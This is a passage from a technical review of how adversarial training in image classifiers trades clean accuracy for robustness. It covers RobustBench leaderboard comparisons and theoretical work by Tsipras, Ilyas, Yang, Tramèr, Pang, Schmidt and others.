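- an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody had published a figure for the same one

The table gives the mean shortfall in percentage points. The number of exact architecture matches is in brackets.

| Track | Models | Best ordinary | Median ordinary | Same or similar architecture | Exact architecture |
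|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model to deploy cares about the best ordinary model available, whatever its design. A researcher studying the effect of adversarial training needs an ordinary model with the same architecture, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and often far more training data.

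On CIFAR-10, the best and median ordinary models score 99.50% and 98.90%, so the choice between them as a reference hardly matters. On ImageNet, they are more than eight points apart. The 105 ordinary ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest scores come from models that saw only one or a few examples of each class, so the median is a rather low reference. Matching models by year changes almost nothing, because ordinary models had reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019 and 91.0% on ImageNet by 2022.

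### Problems with the averages

Bunzel matched 184 models to an architecture, but 94 of those matches are only proxies, meaning related networks. For the WideResNet-70-16, a very large network common among the top entries, he used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

For CIFAR-100 models with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, Bunzel seems to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy as the reference. He puts one such model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. His CIFAR-100 reference for the WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%. Using 80.75% for the six single networks with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture would reduce the mean drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to about 15. The exact-match figure of 14.0 points avoids the problem but comes from only ten models.

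Exact matches have problems too. Bunzel's reference accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, taken from published results, while RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78%. This 1.2-point difference is a noticeable fraction of a 7.9-point loss in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Bunzel counts all 30 matches as exact, although he matched some robust networks with a modified input stage to the nearest standard design.

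Training data probably biases the comparison in the other direction. Many recent robust models are trained partly on generated images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data. Its top-ranked CIFAR-10 model used 300 million of them. An ordinary network trained on the same images might well have higher clean accuracy than Bunzel's reference, in which case making that model robust lowered its clean accuracy by more than his method suggests.

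The averages also include failures and cover models from 2018 to 2024. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they gained almost no robustness for whatever clean accuracy they lost. Another model, a five-layer network designed for provable robustness, has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those published in 2024. On ImageNet it rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

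Some of the study's figure captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the mean in Bunzel's table is 87.49%. All the VanillaBench numbers here come from his tables and text.

### The most robust models

In Bunzel's data, the most robust model on every track uses MeanSparse, which is added to a network after adversarial training. MeanSparse replaces feature values inside the network that are close to their average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. It can also cause gradient masking.

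RobustBench now lists results from an attack that substitutes a smoother operation for MeanSparse when it computes gradients. Under this attack, the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse had appeared to raise a network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the new attack reduced it to 42.25%. MeanSparse no longer leads any of the four tracks.

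Two papers report higher figures than any of the current leaders. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer, though one of its tables has 74.94%. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang and Li, 2024) reports 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy for a giant transformer trained on web-scale data.

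Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent.

| Track | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, strongest attack | RobustBench leader | Higher result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60 / 75.28 | 93.60 / 73.10 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 95.76 / 74.97 (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51 / 87.28 | 95.51 / 84.33 | 95.54 / 84.97 | 97.00 / 86.06 (Wu and colleagues) |
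| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13 / 44.78 | 75.13 / 42.25 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 82.45 / 44.07 (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80 / 62.12 | 78.80 / 58.92 | 78.62 / 59.68 | 83.9 / 71.0 (Wang and Li) |

The results in the last column are not in the RobustBench tables, and a tailored attack could still lower them. There is less reason to expect this than with MeanSparse, since both models are fairly standard transformers without an added operation that interferes with gradients.

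The CIFAR-10 transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, about the same as an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 but 3.7 points below the best ordinary model. Training for robustness may still have lowered its clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained it for 10,000 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data) with the help of 50 million generated images, and they compare it with other robust models rather than with an ordinary transformer trained the same way. Earlier robust models probably lost more clean accuracy than necessary. When Wu and colleagues lowered the TRADES weight on stability from 6 to 2 for a smaller transformer, clean accuracy rose from 93.07% to 95.21% and robust accuracy stayed at about 71%.

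Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also keep clean accuracy high. One such combination has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than the leader's, while its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

### How the cost grows with the budget

All the models on a leaderboard track face the same budget, so the leaderboards can't show how the cost depends on it. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate models at five ℓ∞ budgets as baselines for their own network, which takes the budget as an extra input. The baselines differ only in the budget, so they isolate its effect better than matching published models after the fact. The table shows clean accuracy. A training budget of 0 means ordinary training, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet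 with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images.

| Training budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.09% | 93.09% | 91.11% | 88.51% | 84.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.37% | 94.67% | 93.22% | 90.91% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.42% | 69.83% | 66.11% | 61.08% | 55.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.38% | 74.54% | 71.43% | 67.18% | 60.24% |
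| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.40% | 60.23% | 58.17% | 55.44% | 51.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 69.84% | 69.08% | 67.50% | 64.43% | 59.82% |

Clean accuracy falls with each increase in the budget in every row. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it drops by 2.0 points at a budget of 1/255 and 11.0 at 8/255, so the drop grows more slowly than the budget. On CIFAR-100, the same network drops 5.6 points at 1/255, more than a quarter of its drop at 8/255.

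Training for a larger budget than necessary also reduces robust accuracy at small budgets. When the attacker can change each value by only 1/255, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained at that budget classifies 86.80% of attacked images correctly, compared with 80.27% for the one trained at 8/255 and 57.86% for the ordinary network. A defender who is confident that attacks will be small should therefore train for small attacks. If the attacks turn out to be larger, however, robust accuracy can be much lower than it would have been with a larger training budget. Under attacks of 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 gets 20.50% right, compared with 43.10% for the one trained at 8/255.

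Whether 11 points is a high price depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, by up to 8/255, and every mistake is equally bad. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-18, which gets none of the attacked images right, the robust one loses 11.02 points on the clean inputs and gains 43.10 on the attacked ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall if

43.10 × q > 11.02 × (1 − q)

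which holds when q is above about 20%. Few systems face attacks that often. For the RobustBench leader, set against Bunzel's 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, the threshold is only about 3%. Of course, mistakes that an attacker chooses may do much more harm than random ones, and then robustness is worth paying for at lower rates of attack.

The loss of clean accuracy can also be small outside image classification. Hou and Liu trained a news article classifier against an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Its clean accuracy was 94.2% with ordinary training and 93.1% with adversarial training at the loosest limit on how different the new words could be. Accuracy under the strongest attacks rose modestly, from 7.9% to 23.3%.

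### Why CIFAR-100 costs more than CIFAR-10

At 8/255, adversarially trained ResNet-18 loses 19.8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 11.0 on CIFAR-10. Relative to the ordinary network's accuracy, the difference is even larger, with losses of 26% and 12%. Bunzel's exact matches show a similar pattern, losing 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10.

The number of classes doesn't explain why clean accuracy drops more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, but ResNet-18 loses only 8.9 points there, or 15% of its accuracy. The number of training images per class doesn't explain the difference either, at least on its own, since CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both have 500, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

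The same nominal budget may be a more severe threat on some datasets than on others. When Hou and Liu attacked the ResNet-18 models trained at 8/255, accuracy fell by 64% of its clean value on CIFAR-100, 49% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on Tiny-ImageNet. One possible explanation is that CIFAR-100 images lie closer to the boundaries between classes, but neither Hou and Liu nor Bunzel tested this or any other explanation.

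## Would robustness cost accuracy even with unlimited data?

Robustness would reduce clean accuracy on some tasks even with unlimited data, as simple artificial examples prove. Researchers still disagree about whether photographs resemble those examples. If data were no limitation, a learner could know exactly how likely each label is for every input. It could then use the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label and has the highest possible clean accuracy. Robustness necessarily lowers accuracy if every classifier that resists attacks well is less accurate than the Bayes classifier.

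### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave the best-known example. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy, where η is a small number, plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1.

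With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the signal at 0.03. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise is at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that predicts the label from this sign has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%.

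Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This is tiny compared with the noise in any one weak feature, but the attacker can push all the weak features the same way. Their average then moves from around 0.03y to around −0.03y, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

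Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for any ε of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The strong-feature classifier reaches the bound exactly, since 19 × 5% is 95%.

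The factor of 19 arises because the attacker can make inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable. When an input has label +1 and a correct strong feature, the attack gives its weak features the distribution that normally goes with label −1. The input then looks just like an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. The classifier has to give both the same answer, which is correct for only one of them. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

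Neither a larger model nor more data would help, because the theorem applies to any classifier, and even the Bayes classifier is vulnerable. Adversarial training works as intended in this setting. For slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

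However, the conflict depends on the size of the attacker's budget. An attacker limited to ε = 0.01 could move the average only from 0.03 to 0.02, and the averaging classifier would still be right about 97.7% of the time, more often than a classifier using the strong feature. The example therefore applies to photographs only if they contain many weak signals that a change of 8/255 can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar when they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly related to the label, whereas adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain strength. When they added weaker pixels to an ordinary classifier, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

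### Stripes as narrow as the budget

Zhang and colleagues used an even simpler artificial distribution to motivate TRADES. Each input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into intervals of width ε, and the label alternates from one interval to the next.

The best classifier on clean data labels every stripe correctly and has 0% clean error. But every point is within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer, and its robust error is 100%. If a classifier instead labels every point positive, no attack can change its answer. Its clean error and robust error are both 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

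This conflict disappears if the stripes are wide enough. If they are ten times as wide as the budget ε, an attacker can defeat the best clean classifier only on points within ε of an edge, which are about 20% of the total. No other classifier would have a lower robust error, because two points on opposite sides of an edge and 2ε apart can both be moved to the point halfway between them. Any classifier gives only one answer there, so it must be wrong for one of the two. Attacks still cause errors, but robustness no longer requires giving up any clean accuracy.

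In the original version, moving a point by ε usually puts it where the other label is correct. The definition of robust error still uses the old label, so a classifier that labels the new point correctly counts as wrong. It isn't obvious that a classifier should pass this test.

### Predictive but fragile features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for weak signals of the kind Tsipras and colleagues had described in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. For two classes, with labels +1 and −1, the definitions are:

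- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] is also positive, so that it still tends to agree after the worst permitted change.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition but an attacker can make its average agreement with the label negative.

In their first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they recorded the values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then took another training image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the network gave nearly the same values as for x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. The new image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the random starting image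 should have no consistent relation to the label.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network instead. The perturbation budgets are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
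| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training gave substantial robustness when the images came from the robust network, but almost none when they came from the ordinary one. Changing the training images can therefore make an ordinarily trained network much more robust, although adversarial training on the original images still gave far more robustness.

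The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own to classify images. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class t and used a targeted attack to alter the image until an ordinary network classified it as t. They then relabelled the altered image as t. The changes were at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm and very hard to see, so the whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

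When t was chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, t was always the next class in the list, so every picture of a cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would call real cats deer and get nearly everything wrong, but the network trained on them got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet that groups animals into nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random t and 64.4% when t was the next class.

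Training on altered cats taught the network to recognise real deer, so the attacks must have added patterns that help to identify deer. This also helps to explain why attacks made for one network can fool another. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, the ones that learned most from them tended to be the ones that attacks on the original network fooled most often.

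Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that don't transfer between models and that a new network can't learn to classify from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. The 63.3% figure is also in some doubt, because Gabriel Goh found that attacks with random targets slightly alter the robust features too, and that a network can get a small amount of test accuracy from this. The 43.7% is harder to explain this way, because in that case the robust features point to the wrong class.

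These experiments are good evidence that ordinary networks use fragile features, but they don't show whether a network could be as accurate without them. If a picture of a cat contains both a fragile pattern and visible ears, and either is enough to identify it, then ignoring the pattern doesn't reduce accuracy. Robustness necessarily reduces accuracy only if some images can't be identified from their robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe a distribution with non-robust features on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a different classifier that is accurate and fragile.

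### How far apart are images of different classes?

The main reply to these arguments is that the classes in image datasets are too far apart for the conflict to arise. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If two images are more than 2ε apart, no attack can turn both into the same image. The table shows the smallest distances found. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a selection of ImageNet classes.

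| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances exceed 2ε on all four datasets after a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images are removed from the last two. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while two attacks of 8 levels each can close a gap of at most 16.

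Yang and colleagues then prove that separation of this kind makes perfect accuracy and perfect robustness compatible. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define a score

f(x, i) = (distance from x to the nearest possible member of class i) / r

and answer with the class whose score is lowest. An unaltered input belongs to its own class, so its score for that class is 0, and its score for every other class is at least 2. Changing the input by less than r moves each score by less than 1. The correct class therefore stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the answer can't change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

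They conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They argue that Tsipras and colleagues' example doesn't apply to images because its classes overlap. In that example, the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normally distributed noise can take any value, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that any two images of different classes that could occur are some minimum distance apart, and distances measured on a finite sample can't establish that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that nearly identical images of different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

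But samples can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. Suppose we drew 60,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above. Two examples differ randomly in each of 10,000 weak features, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of these differences. The closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, while 2ε is only 0.12. These data would pass the separation test, even though robustness provably lowers accuracy on this distribution. Photographs are also high-dimensional, and two unrelated ones nearly always differ greatly at some pixel, whatever they show.

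The classifier in the proof also can't be built in practice, because it needs the distance from x to the nearest possible cat, including cats nobody has photographed. A new picture of a cat might well be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. The result still rules out one simple explanation for the loss of accuracy, that the benchmarks contain pairs of images no classifier could get right under attack. A network with perfect clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set exists. The result doesn't show that any training method could find it without seeing the test labels, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained did much better on training images than on test images.

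*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured 13 other datasets and found that eight were fully separated. The remaining five contained examples with very similar features but different labels.

### Uncertain labels and the limits of recent theory

Yang and colleagues assume that each image has one certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, drop this assumption, giving the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If labels are uncertain, even the Bayes classifier makes some mistakes. Requiring the same answer throughout each image's neighbourhood adds more mistakes, because a different label is more likely to be correct for some neighbours.

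For CIFAR-10, they estimate that certified robust accuracy, the share of test images on which a method can prove that no permitted change causes a mistake, can't exceed 67.49%. The best result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023. The ceiling depends on an estimate of how probable each label is around each image, which nobody can observe directly. Yang and colleagues would put the ceiling at 100% for the same dataset if its images are representative, so the answer depends mostly on the assumptions about labels.

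The most general recent result favours the view that the cost can be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest possible robust error, for two classes and no limit on complexity. They prove that the two decision boundaries are close together when ε is small:

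- If the Bayes boundary is smooth, they are at most a constant times ε apart.
- If the boundary has corners, they are at most a constant times √ε apart.

The proof requires the probabilities of the two labels to change steadily across the Bayes boundary. Near the boundary, both labels are almost equally likely, so moving it slightly causes few additional mistakes. This requirement excludes the striped example from Zhang and colleagues, where the label switches abruptly and the stripes narrow as the budget shrinks.

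Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on classifiers that were too simple. They cite Nakkiran, who argued that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy, and describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers. That description of Tsipras and colleagues' work is too narrow, because their theorem applies to any classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues hold the distribution fixed and ask what happens as ε shrinks, while Tsipras and colleagues set ε to at least twice the weak signal. The strong feature in the Tsipras example also takes only two values, which Morris and colleagues' assumptions rule out.

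For images, the bound may be too loose to be useful. In the smooth case, the constant multiplying ε is proportional to the number of dimensions. CIFAR images have 3,072 dimensions, so at ε = 8/255 the bound is about 96 times another constant that depends on the data. No two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so unless that constant is around 0.01 or less, the theorem allows the robust boundary to be anywhere. With finite data, the number of examples needed for the guarantee also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

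Other recent theory confirms that the answer depends on the data distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for classes whose features follow normal distributions, adversarial training with unlimited data loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy in some cases and none in others.

Even with unlimited data, whether robustness reduces clean accuracy depends on the features. Suppose an input has two features with independent noise, and an attacker can change each by 0.2. If both features have mean 0.5y and equally large noise, the attack reduces both signals to 0.3y. Weighting them equally is still best, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Now suppose the first feature has mean y and a noise standard deviation of 1, while the second has mean 0.2y and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The second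 is more informative, but the attacker can cancel its signal completely. The most robust classifier therefore ignores it, and clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.1%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, presents the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as holding for certain data distributions. No theorem proving such a trade-off shows whether photographs follow one of these distributions.

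### Changes that alter the true label

All the measures so far assume that the correct label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption can fail. In one of their examples, changing twenty pixels turns an MNIST 3 into a 5. A model that still classifies the image as a 3 would count as robust but be wrong, an error they call excessive invariance.

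They produced such images automatically by finding the nearest training digit of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changing the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also made some by hand in an image editor. They asked 40 people to label the images, and counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic images and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

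One test used a model whose developers had proved that at least 87% of MNIST test images keep their original label under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 of the automatic images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the guarantee suggested it would, but it agreed with the human viewers on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was valid, but many of these images had been changed so that the original label was no longer correct.

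Adversarial training seems to make this problem worse. Among the automatically generated images at 0.3 that viewers labeled differently from the originals, an ordinary network gave the new human label to 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that budget gave it to none. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of budgets and found that the networks' labels matched people's less often as the training budget rose. Even training at budgets below 0.1, which are too small to change a digit's identity in most cases, left networks more prone to this mistake than ordinary training did.

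They explain the problem in terms of distance. Let ε* be the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. A model that is robust to changes larger than ε* must get some altered images wrong. If it is robust only to changes smaller than ε*, it may still be fooled by larger changes that leave the label intact, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. No single limit on the size of changes avoids both mistakes unless the distance measure always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone who had such a measure could classify images perfectly by comparing each one with a single labelled example from every class, so finding the measure is as hard as the original task.

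Excessive invariance didn't lower clean accuracy in this comparison, where all the models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to what they call overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. But it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, and it works because the dataset contains only tidy, centred digits. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the images during training, the networks agreed with people more often on altered digits, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

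Excessive invariance is therefore a poor explanation for the clean accuracy that CIFAR-10 models lose. It is a stronger reason to distrust robust accuracy at large budgets, where a perfect classifier would score worse than one that ignores real changes. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite changes of 25/255 that reliably misled people, about three times the usual budget of 8/255. Only experiments with human viewers can establish whether changes of 8/255 can also mislead people.

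### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) that the usual training objective makes robustness and accuracy conflict even where the correct label never changes. Adversarial training compares the model's prediction for the altered image x′ with the label probabilities of the original image x. If the true probabilities at x and x′ differ, this penalizes a model that predicts both correctly.

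Suppose there are only two equally common images, and the attacker can change either into the other within the perturbation budget. The first is a cat with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has an average worst-case KL divergence of about 0.13 from the truth. A model that outputs 0.8 for both images has an average of 0.03. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model, although its probabilities are wrong for both images.

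Pang and colleagues propose comparing the prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′ instead. For each image, the two errors are:

Usual robust error: max over x′ of KL( true probabilities at x ‖ model's probabilities at x′ )

Redefined robust error: max over x′ of KL( true probabilities at x′ ‖ model's probabilities at x′ )

They call the second SCORE, for self-consistent robust error. A model that outputs the true probabilities for every input has a SCORE of zero and the highest possible clean accuracy, so the two goals no longer conflict.

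Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′, so SCORE can't be computed for real images. Pang and colleagues therefore replace the KL divergence with a distance metric, which obeys the triangle inequality. They prove that the usual error and SCORE then differ by at most C, the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error is useful until it reaches C. Below C, the model's predictions are smoother than the true probabilities, and further training can make SCORE worse.

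Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with squared error. This raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.47% to 83.50%, while accuracy under AutoAttack went from 49.14% to 49.44%. The change recovered only a small part of the lost clean accuracy. They accept that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data.

The redefinition changes the training objective but usually not how robust accuracy is scored. If the most probable label is the same at x and x′, the same answer is correct under both definitions. In the cat example, that answer is "cat" for both images, and the smoothed model gives it even though its probabilities are inaccurate. This kind of objective lowers clean accuracy only when the smoothing is strong enough to change the model's answer.

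The definitions give different results when an attack changes the most probable label, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. There, an attacked input with label +1 looks almost certain to have label −1. Under the redefinition, the Bayes classifier is right to answer −1, so it has no robust error, even though the attacker has reversed nearly every answer. This way of counting makes sense for a drawing of a 3 that someone has turned into a 5, but much less sense for a malicious program altered to resemble a harmless one, because the program is still malicious.

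## How much of the cost comes from too little data or too small a model?

More data and larger networks have recovered at least half of the clean accuracy that early robust models lost on CIFAR-10, and they have raised robust accuracy even more. An ordinary network can reach about 95% clean accuracy with the standard training set of 50,000 images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that a robust network needs far more. Under attack, the paper's adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so its robustness generalized much worse than its clean accuracy.

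### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues explain this with an artificial task. Each input x has d features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features are yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers. The learner averages yx over its n training examples and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier.

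Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. After one training example, w is θ plus noise five times as large as the signal. It still classifies more than 99.9% of clean inputs correctly, because the margin y(w·x) averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out when the classifier adds up 10,000 features.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can stop the noise in the weights from cancelling out. The attack reduces the margin of any linear classifier by 0.25 × ‖w‖₁, and noise increases ‖w‖₁. Here the reduction is about 10,200, which brings the average margin down to about zero, so the classifier gets about half its inputs wrong. After ten training examples, the weights are much less noisy, so the attack reduces the margin by only about 3,800 and robust accuracy is also above 99.9%.

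Schmidt and colleagues prove that when the noise is low enough for one example to give 99% clean accuracy, 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. With 100 times as many features, the learner needs ten times as many examples. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the best available estimate of θ is so small that the attacker can subtract it from every input. A learner that has seen only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart, and its robust accuracy is no better than guessing.

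The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is exactly +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value needs only one training example for both clean and robust accuracy. MNIST is close to this case. Adding a thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness, while a similar layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

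This theory explains low robust accuracy but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In the worked example, w = θ is the best classifier with or without an attacker, and the learner finds it the same way in both cases.

### Correct labels can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for the lost clean accuracy. It studies noiseless linear regression, where the true parameters make no mistakes with or without an attack. The learner has fewer examples than parameters, so many parameter settings fit the data, and it picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

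The simplest case has three parameters, whose true values are 1, 0 and 1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which fixes the third parameter. The smallest solution that fits this example sets the first two to zero, so the first is off by 1 and the second happens to be right. Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, means the first two parameters must add up to 1. The smallest solution then makes each of them 0.5, so both are off by 0.5.

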